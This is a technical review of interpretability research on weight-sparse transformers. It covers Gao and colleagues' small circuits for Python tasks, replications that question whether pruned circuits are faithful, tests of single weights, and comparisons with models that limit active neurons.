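The models have sparse activations too. Whenever a block reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the model keeps only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. The stream itself has no such limit. The model also has one fully dense component, a table with a score for every pair of adjacent tokens, which it adds directly to its logits. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than all the other nonzero weights in the sparsest models combined. The table is easy to interpret because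 it mostly records how often one token follows another, and the sparse weights don't have to store those frequencies.

Gao and colleagues tried the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues as an alternative to top-k projection on a small language modelling task. Strong penalties often switched off every weight, so they set a minimum value for the penalty and started the gates from a random pattern with a fixed sparsity. The gates still gave a slightly higher loss than top-k projection at every sparsity level, not just at high sparsity as in Gale and colleagues' translation model.

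### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues define circuits at the finest level the architecture allows. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one residual channel that a block reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

In each of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens in a short piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer.

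To find the circuit for a task, the method gives every node $i$ a trainable number $\tau_i$ and replaces the node's activation $x_i$ by

$$m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the node's average over the training text. A node with $m_i = 0$ is therefore mean-ablated, on every token and in every example. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

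$$L_{\text{task}} + \kappa\sum_i m_i$$

The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a sigmoid. The search for a good $\kappa$ starts at 0.0001, so a node has to lower the task loss by roughly that much to be worth keeping. For each model and task, Gao and colleagues ran the pruning 256 times with different settings. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 86%. Because pruning tended to distort the probabilities, they also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits.

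This search found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss. The paper measures interpretability as the geometric mean of the number of circuit edges across tasks.

### Circuits about 16 times smaller

The main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that predict Python code equally well overall, as measured by pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

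Part of this gap probably comes from how the method counts edges. It prunes nodes, then counts every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes as an edge, whether or not that weight does anything. If a circuit keeps 30 channels and 30 neurons that read from them, a dense model has 900 edges between the two groups. In a model with 1% of its weights nonzero, the same number of channels and neurons picked at random would have about nine, though a working circuit would have more. The 16-fold difference in edges could therefore occur with a smaller difference in nodes. Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges directly, which would also make this comparison fairer.

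Still, having fewer connections makes a computation easier to trace, because whoever traces it has to account for each one. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since ablating only their few nodes severely damaged performance.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation, which freezes each supposedly irrelevant node at its average value, is a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It replaces each of those nodes' values with values the node takes on random training text, and it requires any two values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. The circuits do not fully meet either requirement. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but disputes that the circuits match the model's computation.

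Gao and colleagues rejected a common alternative, activation patching, as too lenient. Activation patching swaps activations between the two examples of a pair and checks which swaps change the answer. In the task about sets and strings, both examples of a pair use the same variable name, so the test would miss the part of the circuit that tracks the name.

### How one model closes a string

Circuit size is only a proxy for whether a person can understand it, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because they seemed simple. The simplest selects either a single or a double closing quotation mark.

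It relies on one attention head. In attention, each position in the text has a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current position's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of each position so far, and outputs a weighted average of the values $v_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The circuit works in four steps:

1. The word vector of the opening token activates one residual channel for a double quotation mark and another for a single one.
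2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn these into two new channels. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in a later layer uses the first new channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so the head attends mainly to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the current position.
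4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The nodes are the two neurons, the attention head's three channels (query, key and value), and seven reads and writes of residual channels. Six edges are in the MLP and three are in the attention head.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so treating the query as constant is a good but imperfect simplification.

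The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges, including the nine in the circuit. With so few connections, Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by reading the weights, without any examples of the task. On ordinary code, they found that the channel carrying the copied value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They selected this channel as a particularly clear example, and other nodes had less consistent meanings.

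The quote-type channel resembles the opposite pairs in the toy models, because it stores "double" as a positive value and "single" as a negative one. A string has only one opening mark, so the two never occur together and do not interfere. One could equally call them one feature with two values. Either way, as in the two-feature example, a limit on nonzero weights does not discourage the arrangement.

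### Counting brackets, and a predicted failure

A second circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or, if it is nested inside another list, with two. The word vector of an opening bracket activates three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 adds them up in one value channel. This head's queries are almost zero, so it gives every position the same weight. Its output is therefore proportional to

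$$\frac bn$$

where $b$ is the number of opening brackets so far and $n$ is the number of tokens. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.

A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, which is an additional trained term $e^s$ in the denominator of the attention formula. The weights on actual positions then add up to

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

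instead of 1. The query $q$ is the nesting depth. If it is small, the sink dominates and the head outputs almost nothing. If it is large, the sink hardly matters, and the head's output makes the model predict two closing brackets.

This explanation predicts two mistakes. The head counts opening brackets anywhere in the text, so an unmatched one in a comment above a flat list should make the model treat the list as nested. The model did make this mistake, wrongly predicting two closing brackets.

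The other mistake comes from averaging over the tokens. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket in 10 tokens, for a depth of 0.1, and a nested list has two in 10 tokens, for a depth of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has a depth of only 0.05, so the model should classify it as flat. Gao and colleagues tested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the nested lists got longer, the depth channel's activation fell and so did the probability of the correct answer, until the model closed them with a single bracket.

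These failures occurred in the unpruned model, on inputs that were not used to find the circuit, so they are better evidence for the explanation than the ablation tests. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count brackets in the same way, although they could fail for other reasons.

The diagram of this circuit shows only seven nodes and four edges. It omits the 283 edges that connect the circuit's six channels to the rest of the network, as well as 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

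They also simplified it by hand. A head in layer 3 writes to the same depth channel as the head in layer 2, apparently just to amplify the signal, so they deleted the layer 3 contribution and scaled up the other. They warn that merging nodes like this can hide superposition. They checked that most of the layer 3 contribution was redundant by replacing it with a linear function of the layer 2 one, which raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero.

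The third circuit determines whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that creates the set or string. When the name appears again later, a head in layer 6 attends to the position with the copied name and copies the type from there. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are less confident in this account than in their accounts of the first two circuits.

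All three circuits are much simpler than average. In the scaling experiments, the average circuit had from several hundred to several thousand edges, depending on the model.

### Capability, circuit size and width

Gao and colleagues trained models with many combinations of total size and number of nonzero weights. They changed the total size by widening the models while keeping the number of layers the same.

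| Change | Pretraining loss | Average circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | rises | shrinks |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | falls | shrinks |
| More training text | falls | usually grows |

Making a model of fixed size sparser therefore makes its circuits smaller but reduces its capability, while widening it improves both. Each neuron in a wider model has fewer connections, but there are more possible places for them. This is the same effect as in the counting argument, where the position of a nonzero weight carries information. The number of possible positions grows 256-fold from the smallest model (7.4 million total weights) to the largest (1.9 billion), so each nonzero weight can carry about eight more bits.

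These results fit the two-feature example, where sparse weights need spare width to separate the features without losing any. But they are indirect evidence about superposition, because the experiments didn't measure how many features a model represents or how much their directions overlap. Circuits would also shrink if a model dropped its rarer features, and the higher loss of sparser models at fixed size suggests that models do drop some. Dropped features explain the smaller circuits of wider models less well, because those models also predict better.

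Another of the paper's tests was less favourable to sparsity. If a node simply marks whether a concept is present, two values should be enough for it, so Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a step function with two trained levels. The average task loss rose from 0.15 to roughly 0.25–0.5, compared with 0.69 for guessing between the two answers. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, the step functions tended to be less harmful in wider models, though the results were noisy. But with total size fixed, they were less harmful in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size. This may be because models with very few connections have to encode more information in the strength of each activation.

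Some nodes with more than two values are still easy to understand. The depth channel in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, one each for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. The values of some key channels increase steadily through the text, which lets an attention head favour recent tokens.

### Effects on activation sparsity

Sparse weights also changed the activations. Entries of the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. At the end of the model, kurtosis rose from roughly 10 to roughly 70 as they reduced the number of nonzero weights or widened the model. Every model used the same rule of keeping a quarter of the activations, so that rule cannot explain the rise. But a few channels with very large values could have raised the kurtosis even if most entries did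 not move closer to zero.

Gao and colleagues also varied the share of activations the models could keep, while holding the total size and the number of nonzero weights fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between pretraining loss and circuit size, but beyond a certain point, more of it made the tradeoff worse than at other settings. They report that sparse weights let a model keep more activations before its features become polysemantic. The two kinds of sparsity therefore seem to be partial substitutes. The best of these models used both, so the clean circuits cannot be attributed to sparse weights alone.

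### Bridges to a dense model

All the circuits so far come from models that started out with the aim of being sparse. To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with a pair of translators, called a bridge, before every attention block and every MLP. At location $i$, an encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's activations $h_i^{d}$ into the sparse model's activations $h_i^{s}$, and a decoder $g_i$ converts them back. The decoder is linear, while the encoder also sets all but the largest values to zero. One part of the training loss measures how well they translate:

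$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h_i^{d}),\,h_i^{s}\bigr) + \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h_i^{s}),\,h_i^{d}\bigr)$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Two further parts concern hybrids of the models. One hybrid runs the dense model up to location $i$, translates its activations and lets the sparse model finish. The other starts with the sparse model and finishes with the dense one. Training penalises any difference between the hybrids' predictions and those of the original dense model.

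Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. But a four-layer model has eight blocks, and so 256 mixtures, so the method uses only those that switch between sparse and dense once.

Gao and colleagues used the bridges to edit the dense model. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel for the type of quotation mark. They then took a prompt with a double-quoted string and changed the dense model's activations by

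$$\Delta h^{d} = \alpha\,(x_{\text{single}} - x_{\text{double}})\,g$$

Here $x_{\text{single}}$ and $x_{\text{double}}$ are the channel's activations for the two versions of the prompt, $g$ is the direction the decoder assigns to the channel, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ increased, the dense model's probability of predicting a single closing mark rose steeply.

In another four-layer sparse model, they found a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which have to end in a colon. Editing the dense model in the corresponding direction made it more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

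The edits show that the bridges found directions in the dense model that affect the intended behaviour. The dense model may still compute its answers with different circuits from the sparse model's, because two models can represent the same concept and use it differently. Gao and colleagues also selected the concepts in both cases by hand, and they call the results preliminary.

The losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random seeds. Sparse and dense models therefore tend to have high losses on the same tokens, but so could models with quite different internal workings.

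### Cost and remaining superposition

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability, largely because the hardware runs no faster when zeros are scattered through the weights. Many neurons also become permanently inactive during training, and Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores too few patterns of connections. Selecting the largest weights and activations also takes significant time. They tried faster approximate selection, which worked for most of training as long as the last few steps used exact selection. In some early runs, however, the approximation divided each matrix into groups that matched its rows, which imposed an unintended structure on the weights.

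Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse training is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. In a post introducing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao wrote that the goal is instead to train a model about as capable as GPT-3 that researchers can understand completely. If sparse and dense models share common types of circuit, researchers could learn from such a model what to look for in larger ones. Gao and colleagues also propose training bridged sparse models on narrow but important kinds of text, for example to study deception or refusal in an existing model.

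Some superposition seems to remain. Especially in the more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may be useful to the model, or that the models may still be too narrow. Their layers have thousands of units, whereas sparse autoencoders, which re-express a dense model's activations as a few active features at a time, often have millions. The gains from width so far fit the second explanation, but nobody has tested it with layers that wide.

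The method has also proved hard to scale. The paper describes going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable as a challenge, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed this limit and the large amount of compute required as open problems. Later studies have mostly reused the released models or trained small ones. OpenAI released the model containing the bracket and variable circuits as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, including the zeros. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse coding model from the same work. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the same training method to small models, but its main comparison uses a sparsity of only 75%. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for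 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts existing models, but it reduces the connections between positions in the text, not the number of nonzero weights.

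## Tests of the small circuits and of single weights

The main evidence that sparse weights make a transformer easier to understand is that its circuits are small. Gao and colleagues found them to be about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. But a small circuit is a good explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it does the task in the same way as the full model. Jacob Drori's February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms most of the result about size but gives several reasons to doubt that the circuits are faithful.

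### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained three sparse two-layer transformers and one dense one on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. Drori then pruned each model to look for the smallest circuit that could do each of three tasks.

| Task | Example, ending with the token to predict | Sparse models with smaller circuits than the dense one |
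|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | when mia was at the park, she | all three |
| Two names | when rita was at the house, alex hugged her | all three |
| Questions | why do you want that key? | two of three, by a smaller margin |

The result about circuit size therefore mostly holds for ordinary language and for much smaller models. The objection that counting edges puts dense models at a disadvantage can't explain the smaller circuits in the first two tasks, because Drori counted nodes in the replication. The comparison is rough, though, because the models had anywhere from 0.5 million to 1.4 million nonzero weights.

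Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of using mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues did, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. This change matters for everything that follows.

### Four signs of unfaithful circuits

Pruning is a kind of training. It doesn't change the weights, but it searches very many possible sets of nodes for one that gives the right answers. Choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000, for example, can encode about 290 bits of information. Earlier work found that a network with random weights can do well on vision tasks once parts of it are masked. This result goes further than the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which the subnetwork still has to be trained.

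To test whether pruning could create a circuit that the model does not use, Drori made up a nonsense version of the pronoun task. The correct next token was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the token the rule required. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense circuit was larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but only by a factor of three, so a circuit's small size is weak evidence that the model uses it.

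Pruned circuits can also leave out important attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. The pronoun circuit uses the same head but none of its query or key channels. With every query and key set to zero, the head gives each of the $n$ positions the same weight, $1/n$. The circuit still works because the head's value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average comes almost entirely from the name. Someone who studied only this circuit would wrongly conclude that the full model never attends specifically to the name. Mean ablation would have the same problem, because it sets the keys to the same average value at every position.

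Some nodes change their role after pruning. In one circuit for the two-name task, a node is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. This change is fairly mild, since male names give the higher value in both. Two other nodes change more. One tracks the gender of the first name in the pruned model but is unrelated to it at the final token in the full model. The other separates questions from statements only after pruning. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a more drastic change in GPT-2 after deleting 30% of its MLP neurons. All 26 attention heads of a known circuit for a similar two-name task were still in place, but the heads that normally promote the right name promoted the wrong one, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time.

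Finally, a circuit can behave differently from the model on new prompts. In the two-name task, the pronoun refers to the first person, and the prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name. There are two rules that fit such prompts:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". One full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.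 Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably exclude such circuits, but this requires knowing about the second rule in advance.

### The layer-norm loophole

One reason so few nodes are enough is the normalisation step, or layer norm, just before the model's final prediction. It divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose that in the full model, 20 nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer, while everything else in the stream has size 100 and is at right angles to that direction. After normalisation, the correct direction has strength

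$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2+100^2}} \approx 0.20$$

Now suppose that a circuit keeps just one of those nodes, and that pruning has also shrunk everything else to size 5. The strength is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+5^2}} \approx 0.20$$

so one node appears to do the work of 20. If the normalisation step still divided by the full model's size of 102, the strength would be only 0.01.

Drori found that the stream was smaller in pruned models. This loophole can be closed by running the full model first, saving the numbers its normalisation steps divide by, and using them in the pruned model. With this change, circuits were much larger at any given loss. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) separately reports that in vision transformers, under a similar restriction, circuits were slightly larger in pruned models than in the dense model. Gao and colleagues' method allows some of the same freedom because it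 rescales a circuit's final logits.

Freezing the normalisation did not make the circuits reliably faithful. It improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 channels but worsened it in one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suspects it may be partly due to chance, because all 100 pruning runs for each model used the same settings.

### Whether the pruning method is to blame

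Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and thinks they are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. This seems right, because circuits from densely trained models have similar problems. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three well-known circuits and found that two differed from the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

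It is less clear how far the criticism applies to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, given the switch to zero ablation. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". One commenter on the post reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits than zero ablation. The coding models may therefore behave differently, but nobody seems to have repeated the four tests on them.

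Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by finding the 20 nodes whose removal most raised the full model's task loss and counting how many were in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly. But the missing nodes tended to be active almost everywhere, with no obvious meaning, and may only have kept other activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. Drori was not convinced that a circuit should have to include them.

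Another commenter, who had seen similar failures, explained how pruning can produce almost any behaviour. Suppose node A adds 3 to the logit of some token and node B subtracts 3, so their effects cancel in the full model. Deleting B but keeping A raises that token's logit by 3. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find and combine many such imbalances, which would explain the nonsense circuit.

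The proposed remedy is to delete random subsets of the other nodes rather than all of them at once, or to let an adversary choose the subsets that do the most damage. In the example, the adversary would leave B in place, and the supposed circuit would fail. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs.

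Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues turn this idea into a definition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). An explanation is mechanistically faithful on an input if every set of components that includes the important ones can produce the model's output. They used adversarial ablation to split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simpler components. In a post introducing the paper, they write that the adversary seemed important for finding the right components, and that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. Neither work tests weight-sparse transformers.

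### Describing when a weight matters

Testing one weight at a time avoids much of this trouble, because the rest of the model stays intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim looked for a short description of when each weight matters. They set the weight to zero and found the positions in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave a language model these positions, with eight tokens of context on each side, and it generated 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for every position.

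To score a description $f$, let $\Delta$ be the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere. Let $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ be the rise from removing it only where $f$ is false, and $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ the rise from removing it only where $f$ is true. The score is

$$\min\left(1-\frac{\Delta_{\text{out}}}{\Delta},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{in}}}{\Delta}\right)$$

A good description has to pick out the positions where removing the weight does nearly all of the damage. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' coding model, the description "the token is 'import' or 'from'" scored almost 1. A description that is true at a random 30% of positions would score about 0.3. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected descriptions that were true at more than half of all positions, so random ones could not score much above 0.5. They set the passing score at 0.75.

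With 100 candidate descriptions per weight, some will pass by luck on the text they were written from, so the best one had to pass on new text. For the strictest measure, the robust rate, that description's average score over ten new samples had to be reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
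| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of a sample of nonzero MLP weights. The coding model is from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models are from Drori. The relative gap between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. The published headline figures differ from the robust rates. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new sample. The later paper's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the three criteria.

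Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking of the models at every passing score they tried and with each of four language models writing the descriptions. The pass rates are much less certain, because they differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which were trained on the same text. However, the sparse one, at about 98% sparsity, is probably Drori's model with 1,024 channels, while the dense one has 128, so some of the gap between them could come from width rather than sparsity.

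### The weights without a description

About 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the coding model, and 90% in the sparse story model, have no robust description. Some of these weights have effects too small to measure. In Drori's sparse model, for example, one neuron responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered", and 66 of its 86 incoming weights had effects below the noise level. Small effects can't explain every case, because only about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 were robustly interpretable.

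Other weights in the unexplained majority may have a clear role that the descriptions cannot express. The Python functions have access to a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't easily test whether a word refers to a person or what happened much earlier in the text. One weight in the coding model matters inside an open string. When the functions had access only to the current token, the best description scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Giving them access to up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83.

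The remaining possibility is that many weights do several unrelated jobs, as superposition would predict. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows a neuron in the coding model that activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". If those are two separate features, the neuron resembles the opposite pairs in the toy models. Lin and colleagues warn that their release has not been fully validated. Nobody has measured how many of the unexplained weights fall into each group, so the robust rates cannot be used to estimate how much superposition is left.

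When a weight does have a description, it can be more specific than a label for the whole neuron. For example, a neuron in the coding model that seems to detect numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. In the speech-verb neuron, some of the 20 strongest incoming weights excite it on words like "said" and "shouted", while others suppress it on "thought" and "believed". These descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count every zero weight as trivially explained, so the explained share of the coding model's weights, about 99%, mostly reflects how sparse the model is.

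### The same comparison with different rules

A model may have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Yang Sheng and Jie Fu trained transformers to choose the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which tasks combined which simpler ones. They compared a dense model with models at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% sparsity to see whether dense and sparse models use the same circuits.

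The measured overlap between two circuits can depend on how ties are broken, a detail that papers rarely report. Sheng and Fu took the ten most important attention heads from the dense model's circuit and from the 75% sparse model's, and divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. On proofs that both models solved, this overlap was 0.67 when ties were broken by list order and 0.03 when they were broken at random. Many heads had exactly the same score, so using list order probably filled both sets with the same low-numbered heads, which makes the higher figure weak evidence for a shared circuit.

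Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, about the same as chance. At the other sparsity levels, the overlap on solved proofs was above the chance average, so the conclusion also depends on which sparse model one picks. Extracting a circuit twice from the same 75% sparse model gave an overlap of about 0.8, but random selections of the same size overlapped almost as much.

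Claims about circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked models trained in three ways by the share of nodes in their circuits. The ranking stayed the same whether they treated each head's queries and keys as one node or two, but it changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. That change is a reason to compare circuit sizes at several target losses, as Gao and colleagues did in their main comparison.

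Removing nodes from the otherwise intact model gave a clearer result. Some nodes appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the simpler proofs that make them up. Removing these nodes from a 75% sparse model cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. These nodes therefore contribute to combining proof steps, regardless of what else is in the circuit.

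### What the tests leave standing

The best-supported explanations of sparse models are those whose predictions have been checked on the full model, as with the two mistakes predicted from the bracket-counting circuit. The problems with pruning do not affect this evidence, and the nonsense circuit would have failed such a test. But only a few hand-picked circuits have this kind of support, and the average circuit is far too large for anyone to derive similar predictions by hand.

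The evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits is weaker. In two studies, pruning produced smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, measured by both nodes and edges. But the layer-norm loophole shrinks circuits, possibly by different amounts in sparse and dense models. Drori suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. No published study seems to have done this yet.

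## Sparse activations compared with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues' best models had sparse activations as well as sparse weights, so their small circuits don't isolate the effect of either kind of sparsity. Other studies have made only the activations sparse and left the weights dense.

### What each limit rules out

Write $a(x)$ for the activations of a layer's neurons on input $x$, and $W$ for the layer's weights. The two limits are

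$$\lVert a(x)\rVert_0 \le K \;\text{ for every input } x, \qquad\qquad \lVert W\rVert_0 \le k$$

Sparse activations limit how many neurons are active at once, but each neuron may still read from and write to every channel. Sparse weights limit the number of connections, though every neuron may be active on every input. Sparse activations therefore mainly help to explain a single prediction, because few neurons took part in it, while sparse weights help to explain what a neuron could do on any input.

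Neither limit rules out polysemantic neurons. Suppose one channel marks cats, another marks cars, and a neuron reads both:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{cat}} + x_{\text{car}})$$

Suppose a neuron reads only two of 2,048 available channels, one for cats and one for cars. Its incoming weights are then 99.9% sparse. If cats and cars each occur in 0.05% of inputs and rarely occur together, the neuron is active on about 0.1% of inputs, which is the average for a layer that keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons active. The neuron can therefore easily satisfy limits on both its weights and its activations while still having two unrelated meanings.

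Both limits discourage spreading a feature over many neurons. If each feature takes four neurons and only eight may be active, the layer can represent two features at a time, as long as they use different neurons. With one neuron per feature, it can represent eight. But letting cats and cars share a neuron uses no extra activations, just as two features in opposite directions on one unit used no extra weights in the earlier toy example. Under either limit, the network also needs enough neurons that features don't have to share them.

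### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on simple children's stories. Each has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The models cover every combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and five limits: 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons, or no limit. All the weight matrices are dense.

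Wider models had a lower loss and stricter limits raised it. With $M$ for the number of neurons divided by 256, the loss roughly followed

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, a model needs about 2.3 times the width to make up for reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8. That figure compares sparse models with each other, and the difference from a dense model is larger. The model that Korznikov and colleagues chose for further study has 8,192 neurons per layer, eight of them active, which is eight times as many neurons as the 1,024 in the dense model with the same loss. Widening the model further was less useful, because at 16,384 neurons with eight active, 23% of the neurons were almost never active.

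A language model wrote a description of each neuron based on the text on which the neuron was most active. It then used only that description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron, which half of them did. The interpretability score is the average accuracy over 100 random neurons, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
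| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

This is strong evidence that the activation limit makes neurons easier to describe. The sparse model's score is about 3.5 times as far above chance as that of the dense model with the same loss, and comparison with the dense model of equal width shows that the extra neurons explain only a small part of the gain. However, the test favours strong activations, because the descriptions come from a neuron's strongest activations and the test examples were more likely to include strong activations than weak ones.

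The model also has small circuits. For 15 of 16 prompts, a search found a set of at most 50 neurons that kept the probability of the right next word at 95% or more of its normal value when all other neurons were set to zero. The median was 12 neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". One of them represents a hungry character, and reversing and amplifying its activation made "eat" much less likely.

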